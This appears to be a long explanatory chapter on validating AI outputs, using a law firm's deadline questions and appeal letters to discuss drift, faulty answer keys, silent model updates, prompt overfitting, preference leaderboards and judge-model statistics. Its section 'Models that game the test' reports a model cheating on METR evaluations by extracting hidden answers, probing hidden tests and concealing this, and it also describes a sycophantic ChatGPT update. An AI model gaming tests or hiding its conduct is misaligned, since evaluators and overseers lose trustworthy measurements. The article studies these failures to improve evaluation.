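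## Where does validation fail even with known answers?

Suppose the model got all 180 routine questions right in the law firm's test, and staff stopped checking routine answers. Every deadline has one correct date, which the firm can find. The result can still mislead the firm, because the questions or the model may change after the test, or the answer key may be wrong. Some serious errors are also too rare to appear among 200 questions. A score can also rise without any improvement if the firm keeps adjusting its prompts to the same questions, or if the model passes without doing the work. In the interviews by Hardy and colleagues, people working on products and policy often found even their organisations' own benchmarks inadequate for important decisions.

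### New kinds of cases

Once a tool has earned people's trust, they may use it for work that nobody tested it on. Suppose the firm's staff used to look up tax tribunal deadlines by hand, but start asking the model after months of good answers. The model is right on 99.5% of routine questions and 70% of tribunal questions, which now make up a tenth of the answers that nobody checks. The accuracy of the unchecked answers is then

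0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 96.5%.

The average is still above the firm's 95% threshold, so it would not worry anyone. But errors cost an average of $30 per tribunal answer, while checking each answer would cost $5.

There is some evidence that uses shift in this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. This does not show that growing trust caused the change, but whatever the cause, a test built from the previous year's conversations would have contained too few such requests.

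Inputs can also change for reasons unrelated to trust. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is not a language model, estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared its alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan turned the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

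The researchers did not measure whether the alerts became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have needed attention. But even accurate alerts could have been less useful, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral.

A model's test results in one place can also be a poor guide to its performance in another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted it using its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

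*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that we should expect such differences because patients and measurement methods vary between places and change over time. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test regularly. The hospital could begin in "silent mode", recording the model's output and comparing it with what happened to the patients.

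The law firm could do the same by checking a random sample of current answers each month. Suppose the model is normally right 97% of the time, and the firm checks 50 answers a month and investigates if at least five are wrong. It would get a false alarm about once every 60 months. If accuracy falls to 90%, the chance of an alarm is 57% in the first month and 81% within two months. But if accuracy falls only to 95%, the chance is about 10% a month, so a small decline could go unnoticed for a long time.

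Monthly checks are also slow to expose a problem confined to a few questions. The firm could therefore have its software send a person any question that doesn't match a tested type. It could also count how often each type comes up, which doesn't require working out the correct answers.

### Faulty answer keys

The Epic model is best known for an earlier and apparently simpler failure. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

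In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the discrepancy between the model's results in Epic's tests and at Michigan to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. By this standard, the model could score well by identifying patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

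Singh and his colleagues used a definition closer to the one used by US health authorities, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. He says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. But the definition probably doesn't explain everything. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues used one definition at all four health systems, and the first version's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

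Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, describe a similar problem with five tools for reading medical images. They spent 11 months observing how managers at a major US hospital decided whether to adopt the tools. All five had high accuracy when measured against answers from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them out.

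The managers realized that the answer keys recorded experts' conclusions but left out how they deal with uncertainty. For example, one tool classified abnormal areas as malignant or benign from a single mammogram, while radiologists also use other medical information and may order more scans or a biopsy. Radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers at the first mammogram, so a key based only on their first readings would label some cancers as healthy tissue. A tool could then lose points for finding a cancer the radiologist missed.

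Lebovitz and colleagues studied only image-reading tools at a single hospital, so their findings don't show how common such failures are. Some of the tools' tasks also had no certain answer. One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray, a task on which the same radiologist can give different answers on different days.

Legal deadlines have definite answers, but the firm's answer key could still be wrong. Suppose a court has changed one of its rules, and the lawyers and the model all apply the old version to 3% of the questions. If the model's true accuracy is 94%, the test will show 97%. Having the lawyers work independently won't catch the error, because they make the same mistake.

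*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) advises managers to look beyond a tool's reported performance and find out what its developers treated as ground truth. A hospital could check part of an answer key against biopsy results, and the law firm could check its dates against the court's scheduling notices. Checking whether the court had accepted past filings would be less useful, because a court also accepts documents that arrive well before the deadline.

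### A changed model

A provider can change a model without changing its name. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

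The product around a model can also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tool in March and April 2026. First, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does. Then a bug made the tool repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning if a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Finally, a new instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of the code. The model names stayed the same, and customers whose own software sent requests to the models through the API were unaffected.

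Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems that users reported. The length instruction had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The law firm could likewise miss the session bug if it ran all 200 questions without a break but its staff left sessions open over lunch.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint a one-letter prompt and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers tested whether the averages from two periods differed by more than chance would explain. They found 36 likely changes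 at six of the ten providers, at rates of 0.8 to 2.2 per endpoint per year.

The method would cost about $0.14 a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for asking the model 100 algebra questions every hour. But only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return the necessary probabilities. The method also doesn't show whether a change affects accuracy, or whether it comes from the model or the provider's hardware. The firm could use a detected change as a signal to repeat its own test.

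Even a better model may get questions wrong that its predecessor got right. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), researchers asked models whether documents were relevant to a search. With one of the prompts, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgments wrong that Llama 3 had made correctly.

Such losses can matter more to a firm than an improvement in the average. Suppose the firm's old model got 194 of the 200 deadlines right, and all six errors were on difficult questions that a person checks. A new version gets 196 right, but three of its four errors are on routine questions, whose answers staff accept without checking. If each unnoticed error costs $100, the new version costs the firm $300 more in errors for every 200 questions.

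The best remedy is to keep a fixed set of questions and compare the answers one by one after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the questions automatically whenever the model version, prompts or underlying documents change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes software that blocks an update if it fails the customer's tests. This takes the law firm little work because it already has the correct answers. But the fixed questions won't reveal a change in what staff ask, so the firm still needs its monthly sample of current questions.

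A customer can often delay changes by choosing a dated version of a model. But as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, a provider can still run that version with new instructions or a different limit on answer length. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers also retire dated versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, after which the customer has to validate a replacement.

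### Rare, costly errors

Suppose the firm wants to show that the model makes a disastrous error, such as one that loses a case, less than once in 10,000 questions. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 questions without such an error to be 95% confident. If two lawyers each spend $20 worth of time on every question, the test costs $1.2 million. At 5,000 questions a year, the firm would also need six years to collect enough questions, and the model would probably change several times before then.

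Even a model that is good enough will often fail this test. If its true rate of disasters is one in 20,000, half the firm's limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without one. After a single disaster, the firm would need about 47,000 cases in total to reach the same conclusion. The firm can learn almost nothing about errors this rare from a test of 200 questions. Even a model that made a disastrous error once in 1,000 questions would have an 82% chance of making none in the test.

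These errors can still account for most of the cost. If a disaster costs $1 million and happens once in 10,000 questions, it adds an average of $100 to the cost of each unchecked answer. A $5 check that always caught it would be worth paying for unless disasters happened less than once in 200,000 questions. To justify dropping the check, the firm would have to show that the rate is that low, which would take about 600,000 cases without a disaster, more than it can realistically test.

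The firm can learn more from a small test if it knows when disasters are likely. Suppose they happen only on questions where a court has changed a date after its first order, and these make up one question in 100. To keep the overall disaster rate below one in 10,000, the firm needs a rate below one in 100 on those questions. Testing about 300 of them without an error would be enough. If disasters can also happen in other situations, the test doesn't measure that risk.

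The session bug that Anthropic described shows how easily testers can overlook such a condition. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the company's own use of the product. Even after users reported problems, Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

A second safeguard can help more than a larger test. Suppose the model gives a disastrously late date once in 100 questions, and a separate calendar program misses one in 100 of these errors. Then one such error gets through in every 10,000 questions. But the program may miss more of them if it relies on the same misread court order as the model. If it misses one in 10, one error gets through in every 1,000 questions. The firm could also reduce the harm by setting its internal deadlines a week early, which would give it time to catch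 some mistakes.

### Repeated tuning

A firm that uses the same test to improve its prompts and to measure accuracy will gradually overestimate the model. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 94% with every prompt. Some prompts will score higher than others by luck, and the firm will keep the one with the highest score.

With 200 questions, a score has a standard deviation of

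√(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) = 1.7 percentage points.

The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate. These scores are not independent, because every version faces the same questions. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess is

1.9 × 1.7 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 2.3 points.

The firm will therefore expect about 96% accuracy from instructions that really give 94%, and will wrongly conclude that they meet its 95% threshold.

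The bias can be larger if the firm reads the model's wrong answers and edits the instructions to correct them. For instance, if the model overlooks a local court holiday, someone might add that holiday to the instructions. This fixes the answer to the test question but doesn't help with holidays the test didn't include. After enough corrections, the model could get all 200 questions right while barely improving on new ones.

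A related problem arose with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at measures that included the same kind of rating, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers had become more useful. OpenAI concluded that these trials "didn't have the right signals" to detect the model's sycophancy.

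The firm can deal with repeated tuning by keeping some questions aside. It can compare prompts on one set as often as it likes, then test the chosen version once on the questions it kept aside. If it changes the instructions because of that result, it needs new questions for the next estimate, and the monthly checks supply them. The fixed set that the firm reruns after updates still helps it spot changes, but its score is no longer a fair estimate of accuracy once people have corrected the prompts to suit it.

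### Models that game the test

Models can also raise a score by exploiting the test. METR (2026) encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

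METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
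| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts works only if the remaining tasks are representative, and here it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, but based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

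The same choice can affect a firm's own test. Suppose a model works through 200 tasks with access to the firm's files. It completes 150 without cheating, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its score is 75% if cheating counts as failure, 88% if the firm leaves those tasks out and 90% if cheating counts as success. The model passes in every case if the firm needs 70%, but if the firm needs 80%, the result depends on how it counts cheating, so it has to repair the test and run the 30 tasks again.

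A model that only answers typed questions has little opportunity to look up the answers to a test, but one that can search files or run programs has much more. If the law firm tests such a model on old lawsuits, the folders may contain a later court notice that states the deadline. Finding the notice may not break any rule, but the model will score better than it would on a new lawsuit, where no such notice exists yet. The firm should remove everything dated after the question was originally asked and store the answer key where the model can't reach it.

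The evaluation should also tell the model which methods are off limits, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. Someone should then read the records of what the model did, including on tasks it passed, because successful cheating is scored as a correct answer. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, so even this review may undercount cheating.

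## How can open-ended work be scored without correct answers?

Suppose the law firm's staff also ask the model to draft letters advising clients whether to appeal. This task is open-ended, meaning many different outputs are acceptable and there is no answer key. The firm wants to know the chance that a letter is fit to send as it stands, because that is the *p* in its rule for accepting work unchecked. Many of the usual scores for open-ended work measure something else, such as how closely one letter resembles another or how often people prefer one to the other.

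### Overlap with a reference text

The cheapest method is to have a program compare the model's output with a human-written reference text. ROUGE, a family of metrics designed for summaries, counts the words or phrases that the two texts share. In the simplest version, precision is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, and F1 combines the two as before.

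Suppose the reference is "You must file the appeal by 14 March."

| Output | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must file the appeal by 24 March. | 7 | 88% | 88% | 0.88 |
| The court has to receive your notice no later than March 14. | 3 | 25% | 38% | 0.30 |

The first output would make the client miss the deadline, and the second is correct. Counting pairs of neighbouring words makes the comparison worse, because the output with the wrong date scores 0.71 and the correct one scores 0.

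BERTScore, a later metric, gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. BERTScore then matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. The correct sentence should therefore score higher than it does on ROUGE, since "receive" is somewhat like "file" here. But "14" and "24" are also similar, so the wrong date would probably lower the first sentence's score very little.

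*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls ROUGE and similar metrics ineffective for open-ended questions. A high score means that an output is worded like the reference. This may be useful for a standard contract clause, whose wording hardly varies, but it is little help in judging whether a letter is fit to send.

### Preference votes

Another method is to ask people which of two outputs they prefer. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. If two models have ratings *a* and *b*, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

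1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

The operators choose the ratings that best fit all the votes. Averaging each model's wins instead would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time. If one model leads a second by 100 points and the second leads a third by 100, the first should beat the third 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. This method works only if preferences are consistent in this way, the models are linked through common opponents, and the votes are an unbiased sample.

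In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that the site's practices broke the last condition. Several of them work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

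LMArena, which ran the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference could easily be chance. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a company can pick the luckiest of many results.

The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains by doing this. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. LMArena replies that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. LMArena estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote.

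The margins of error on the identical copies' scores, about 21 points either way, suggest a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points too high on average. Those extra points would raise its predicted chance of beating an equally good rival from 50% to 53%, which could change its rank but would hardly matter to a user.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several versions of a model privately, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A reader who waits for the final score can mostly ignore the luck that comes from testing several versions.

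Singh and colleagues also object that some companies get far more data from the site than others and could use it to train models to please its voters. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 30%. When the researchers trained a model on more of this data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena responds that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the site itself. The experiment still suggests that a model can get better at a particular style of question and answer without getting better at much else.

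Even a perfectly fair rating would only compare the models, without measuring how often their letters are fit to send. If clients prefer the first model's letters to the second's 64% of the time, the first might write a usable letter in 98% of cases and the second in 95%, or the figures might be 30% and 10%. Voters may also prefer a letter for its tone without checking the law, much as the user ratings behind OpenAI's GPT-4o update favoured agreeable answers.

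### Expert rubrics

A rubric gives an absolute score. Experts list criteria for each task and assign points to each criterion, and a grader checks which criteria the output meets. For an appeal letter, the firm's rubric might give five points for the correct deadline, four for a fair account of the chance of success, three for the likely cost and three for plain language.

The total can hide a serious fault. A letter that leaves out the deadline but meets every other criterion gets 10 of the 15 points, or 67%. A letter that gives the deadline and the chance of success but omits the cost and uses legal jargon gets 60%, although it is much less dangerous to send. The firm should therefore decide which criteria a letter must meet and count the letters that meet them all.

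HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubrics written by 262 physicians from 60 countries to 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. They also remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Worst-case performance matters as well as the average because a patient usually gets one reply and acts on it.

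Rubric scores, like other benchmark scores, reflect performance only on the tasks chosen for the test. *MoveBench* (2026) points out that HealthBench and similar tests mostly treat a model as a source of information. They don't test whether the model can guide someone through a personal exercise programme and adjust it over time.

Scores also fall sharply when an output has to meet every criterion. If a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports this stricter measure for GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents. GPT-6 Astra led the test in September 2026, but it met every criterion on only 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who knows only that Astra came first might expect much better work. But some of the failures may involve only criteria that a particular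 user doesn't care about, and 31% would then understate how often the model meets that user's needs.

### Comparison with professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of professionals. The OpenAI researchers selected 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a report or spreadsheet. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

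For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation graded the models. Each grader read the request and its files, then ranked unlabelled work from a person and a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, scored 47.6%. Graders may sometimes have recognised a model by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

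The graders often disagreed, for reasons that the next section takes up. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two graders as

1 − |difference between their scores|.

On average, agreement was 70.8% between two people and 65.7% between a person and an automated grader based on GPT-5. Two graders tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If they knew that a model was weak, and so each picked the person's work at random in 87.5% of cases, they would agree 78% of the time. High agreement may therefore only mean that one side usually wins, and the graders did agree most about the weakest models. The automated grader agreed less with people about the more capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own kind of output.

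Newer models have done much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. But newer models are not always better at this work. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version of the test. On the usual scale, Astra's work would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. Astra still did better than Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

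The tasks also come with complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The law firm should therefore expect weaker letters when staff type a one-line request.

Repeating such a study is difficult as well as expensive. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to grade models on executives' decisions, warns that different graders would produce different scores. The organisers also lose access to the original experts over time, so they cannot easily add new models to the comparison.

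### Win rates and usable work

A win rate can differ greatly from the share of work that is fit to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's outputs that had lost to a person's. The experts considered about 29% of these bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of ratings, they thought the model's work was better than the person's. The rest were acceptable but not as good.

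GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, and 29% of its losing outputs were unfit to use. If it lost the other 61% of comparisons, about 18% of all its outputs (0.61 × 29%) were unfit to use and the other 82% were usable. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that every output that beat or matched a person's was usable, which the experts did not check.

The difference matters when deciding whether to use the model. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, a task costs an average of $361 in professional time, and reviewing the model's attempt costs $86. GPT-5 itself costs less than $1 a task. Suppose a professional tries the model once and redoes the task whenever a person's work would have been better. The expected cost is

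$1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307.

If the professional redoes only the unusable outputs, the cost is

$1 + $86 + 0.18 × $361 = $152.

Someone who treats the win rate as the chance of usable work would expect to save $54 a task instead of $209.

A win rate can also make a model look safer than it is, because it doesn't show how bad the losses are. On these figures, about 1.8% of GPT-5's outputs were catastrophic. If each catastrophe cost more than about $4,700, skipping the $86 review would lose money on average, even if the other bad outputs did no harm. A model that wins far more often could still need a review if its rare failures are expensive enough.

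The firm can measure what it needs by giving its lawyers a random sample of the model's letters and asking whether they would send each one as it stands, rather than which of two letters is better. If they would send 145 out of 200, the pass rate is 72.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 66% to 78%. This pass rate estimates *p*, which no win rate does, though the lawyers still have to decide what makes a letter fit to send.

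### Judge models

Reading hundreds of letters takes a long time, so evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes two main ways of using one. The judge can pick the better of two answers, or it can score a single answer. The number of pairs of models to compare grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 190 for 20. Scoring single answers takes fewer judgments and can produce a pass rate, but the judge may miss small differences, and the scores may change if the evaluator switches judge models.

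Judge models have several known biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites evidence that they favour their own outputs, longer outputs and outputs that contain lists, regardless of quality. Their verdict can also depend on the order in which they see two answers. An evaluator can address this order bias by asking twice, with the answers swapped, but nobody can list every bias and correct each one separately. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining several prompts.

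Evaluators often justify using a judge model by citing how often it agrees with people. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, agreement was 85%. But a judge that agrees with experts this often can still give a misleading pass rate. Suppose 70 of 100 letters are good and the judge misgrades 15 of the 100. If it passes 15 bad letters, the measured pass rate is 85%. If it rejects 15 good ones, the measured rate is 55%. Dorner and colleagues prove that the error can be this large in either direction and can differ between models. At 85% agreement, a judge is therefore guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart.

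A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can reverse their order. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and grades other models by how often their answers match its own. One model gets the same 84 right and six more, so its true score is 90%. It matches the judge on those 84 and on the ten questions both get wrong, so the judge gives it 94%. A better model gets the same 84 right and 11 more, so its true score is 95%. It shares only five wrong answers with the judge, so the judge gives it 89%. Dorner and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when Llama 3 70B graded ten leading models on MMLU. The judge was 79% accurate, but its ranking differed greatly from the true one.

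### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If people label some of the outputs, an evaluator can measure how often the judge is wrong and correct for it. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The judge passes most of the good outputs and, by mistake, some of the bad ones, so

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

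Solving for the true rate gives the formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 138 of the 145 letters that the firm's lawyers would send, and rejects 33 of the 55 that they would not. Its sensitivity is about 0.95 and its specificity is 0.60. It then passes 80% of 2,000 further letters. The corrected rate is

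(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%.

Of every 1,000 letters, about 727 are then good, and the judge passes 691 of them. It also passes 109 of the 273 bad ones, for the observed total of 800. About 14% of the letters it passes are therefore unfit to send. If checks and errors cost the same for letters as for deadlines, the firm needs at least 95% of unchecked letters to be good, so its staff should still read the letters the judge passes.

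In this example, the corrected rate is less precise than an estimate from the 200 labels alone. Its 95% interval is about ±9 points, compared with about ±6 for the labels. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence about the letters. Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, uses them in both ways and narrows the interval to about ±5 points. It is the better choice for letters of the same kind from the same model.

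The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the firm wants to reuse the judge's error rates on unlabelled letters, such as those from a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this requires the judge to make mistakes at the same rates on both models. That assumption can easily fail. For example, the new model's bad letters might be more polished, so that the judge rejects only 40% of them instead of 60%. If the judge again passes 80% of all letters, the firm would calculate a true rate of 73%, but the correct figure would be 57%.

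*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to make a similar assumption about its judge model, which decided whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of the 70 that were similar (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 that were not (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers used these figures to correct the judge's results on 65,704 pairs. To calculate the margin of error, they repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a random sample of the papers and varying the two error rates within the range expected from chance. But none of the labelled pairs compared two human reviews, so the researchers assumed that the judge was equally accurate on those.

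The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.20 passes good letters only slightly more often than bad ones. The denominator is then 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by 20 points. If the two add up to exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad letters equally often and the formula divides by zero. The corrected rate can also be impossible. With the firm's original judge, an observed pass rate of 35% would give −9%, which would mean that the sample was unlucky or that the judge's error rates had changed.

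More labels can narrow the margin of error, but some narrow it more than others. In the firm's example, over half of the uncertainty comes from having only 55 bad letters to measure specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to divide the labelling between the two error rates that makes the margin as small as possible.

A firm has reason to distrust a judge model that reports almost no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored software agents carrying out transactions for customers. The judge detected only about a fifth of the kinds of failure identified in the study. If 5% of replies are failures and a judge catches one failure in five, it has a 37% chance of flagging none of 100 replies. According to the study, a reported failure rate of zero from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people also check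 some of the replies.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

A judge can make human labels go further, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving has a limit. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. However many outputs the judge grades, and whatever unbiased method the evaluator uses to combine its verdicts with *n* human labels, the result is at best as precise as one from

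*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

human labels. Their main result is that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's outputs (provided the verdicts are right at least half of the time). In that case, a judge can at most double the value of the labels.

For example, suppose 94 of a model's 100 letters are good, and the judge is wrong about six of the 100. In the best case, it rejects all six bad letters and six good ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, *ρ*² is 0.47, and 200 labels are worth at most about 376. In the worst case, it passes all 100 letters and saves no labels, like the scorer that passed every deadline.

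In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, most of the possible savings were well below this limit. On MMLU, judges that gave right-or-wrong verdicts did better than doubling the labels only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Llama 3.1 405B also did slightly better than doubling the labels when it graded Llama 3 70B by giving the probability that each answer was right. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 never did better than doubling the labels. Earlier studies that they cite rarely found savings equivalent to more than 50% extra labels. For older automatic metrics such as ROUGE, a 2018 study found about 10%. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the proof applies to any judge, including a human, that makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades.

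The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes a quarter as many, the labels could be worth up to eight times as much instead of twice. This is most likely when a good output is much easier to recognise than to produce, or when a strong model grades a weaker and cheaper one. The firm's judge is wrong about 14.5% of letters, while the model gets about 27% wrong, so the limit of two does not apply. But the judge's verdicts have a correlation of only about 0.61 with the lawyers', so 200 labels combined with the judge are still worth no more than about 320 without it. The firm would gain more by giving the judge a narrower job that it can do almost perfectly, such as checking that the deadline in each letter matches the one in the court's order, and leaving the quality of the advice to its lawyers.

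## What if experts disagree or cannot check the answer?

Measuring the pass rate for the firm's appeal letters requires lawyers who can tell which letters are fit to send. But lawyers may disagree even after reading a letter carefully, and hardly anyone may be able to judge some other work, such as a new mathematical proof. In either case, the firm has no reliable labels for estimating *p*, the chance that an output is right, or for correcting a judge model's mistakes. Unlike a proof, which is valid or invalid even if nobody has managed to check it, a disputed letter may have no single correct verdict.

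### Careless grading and real disagreement

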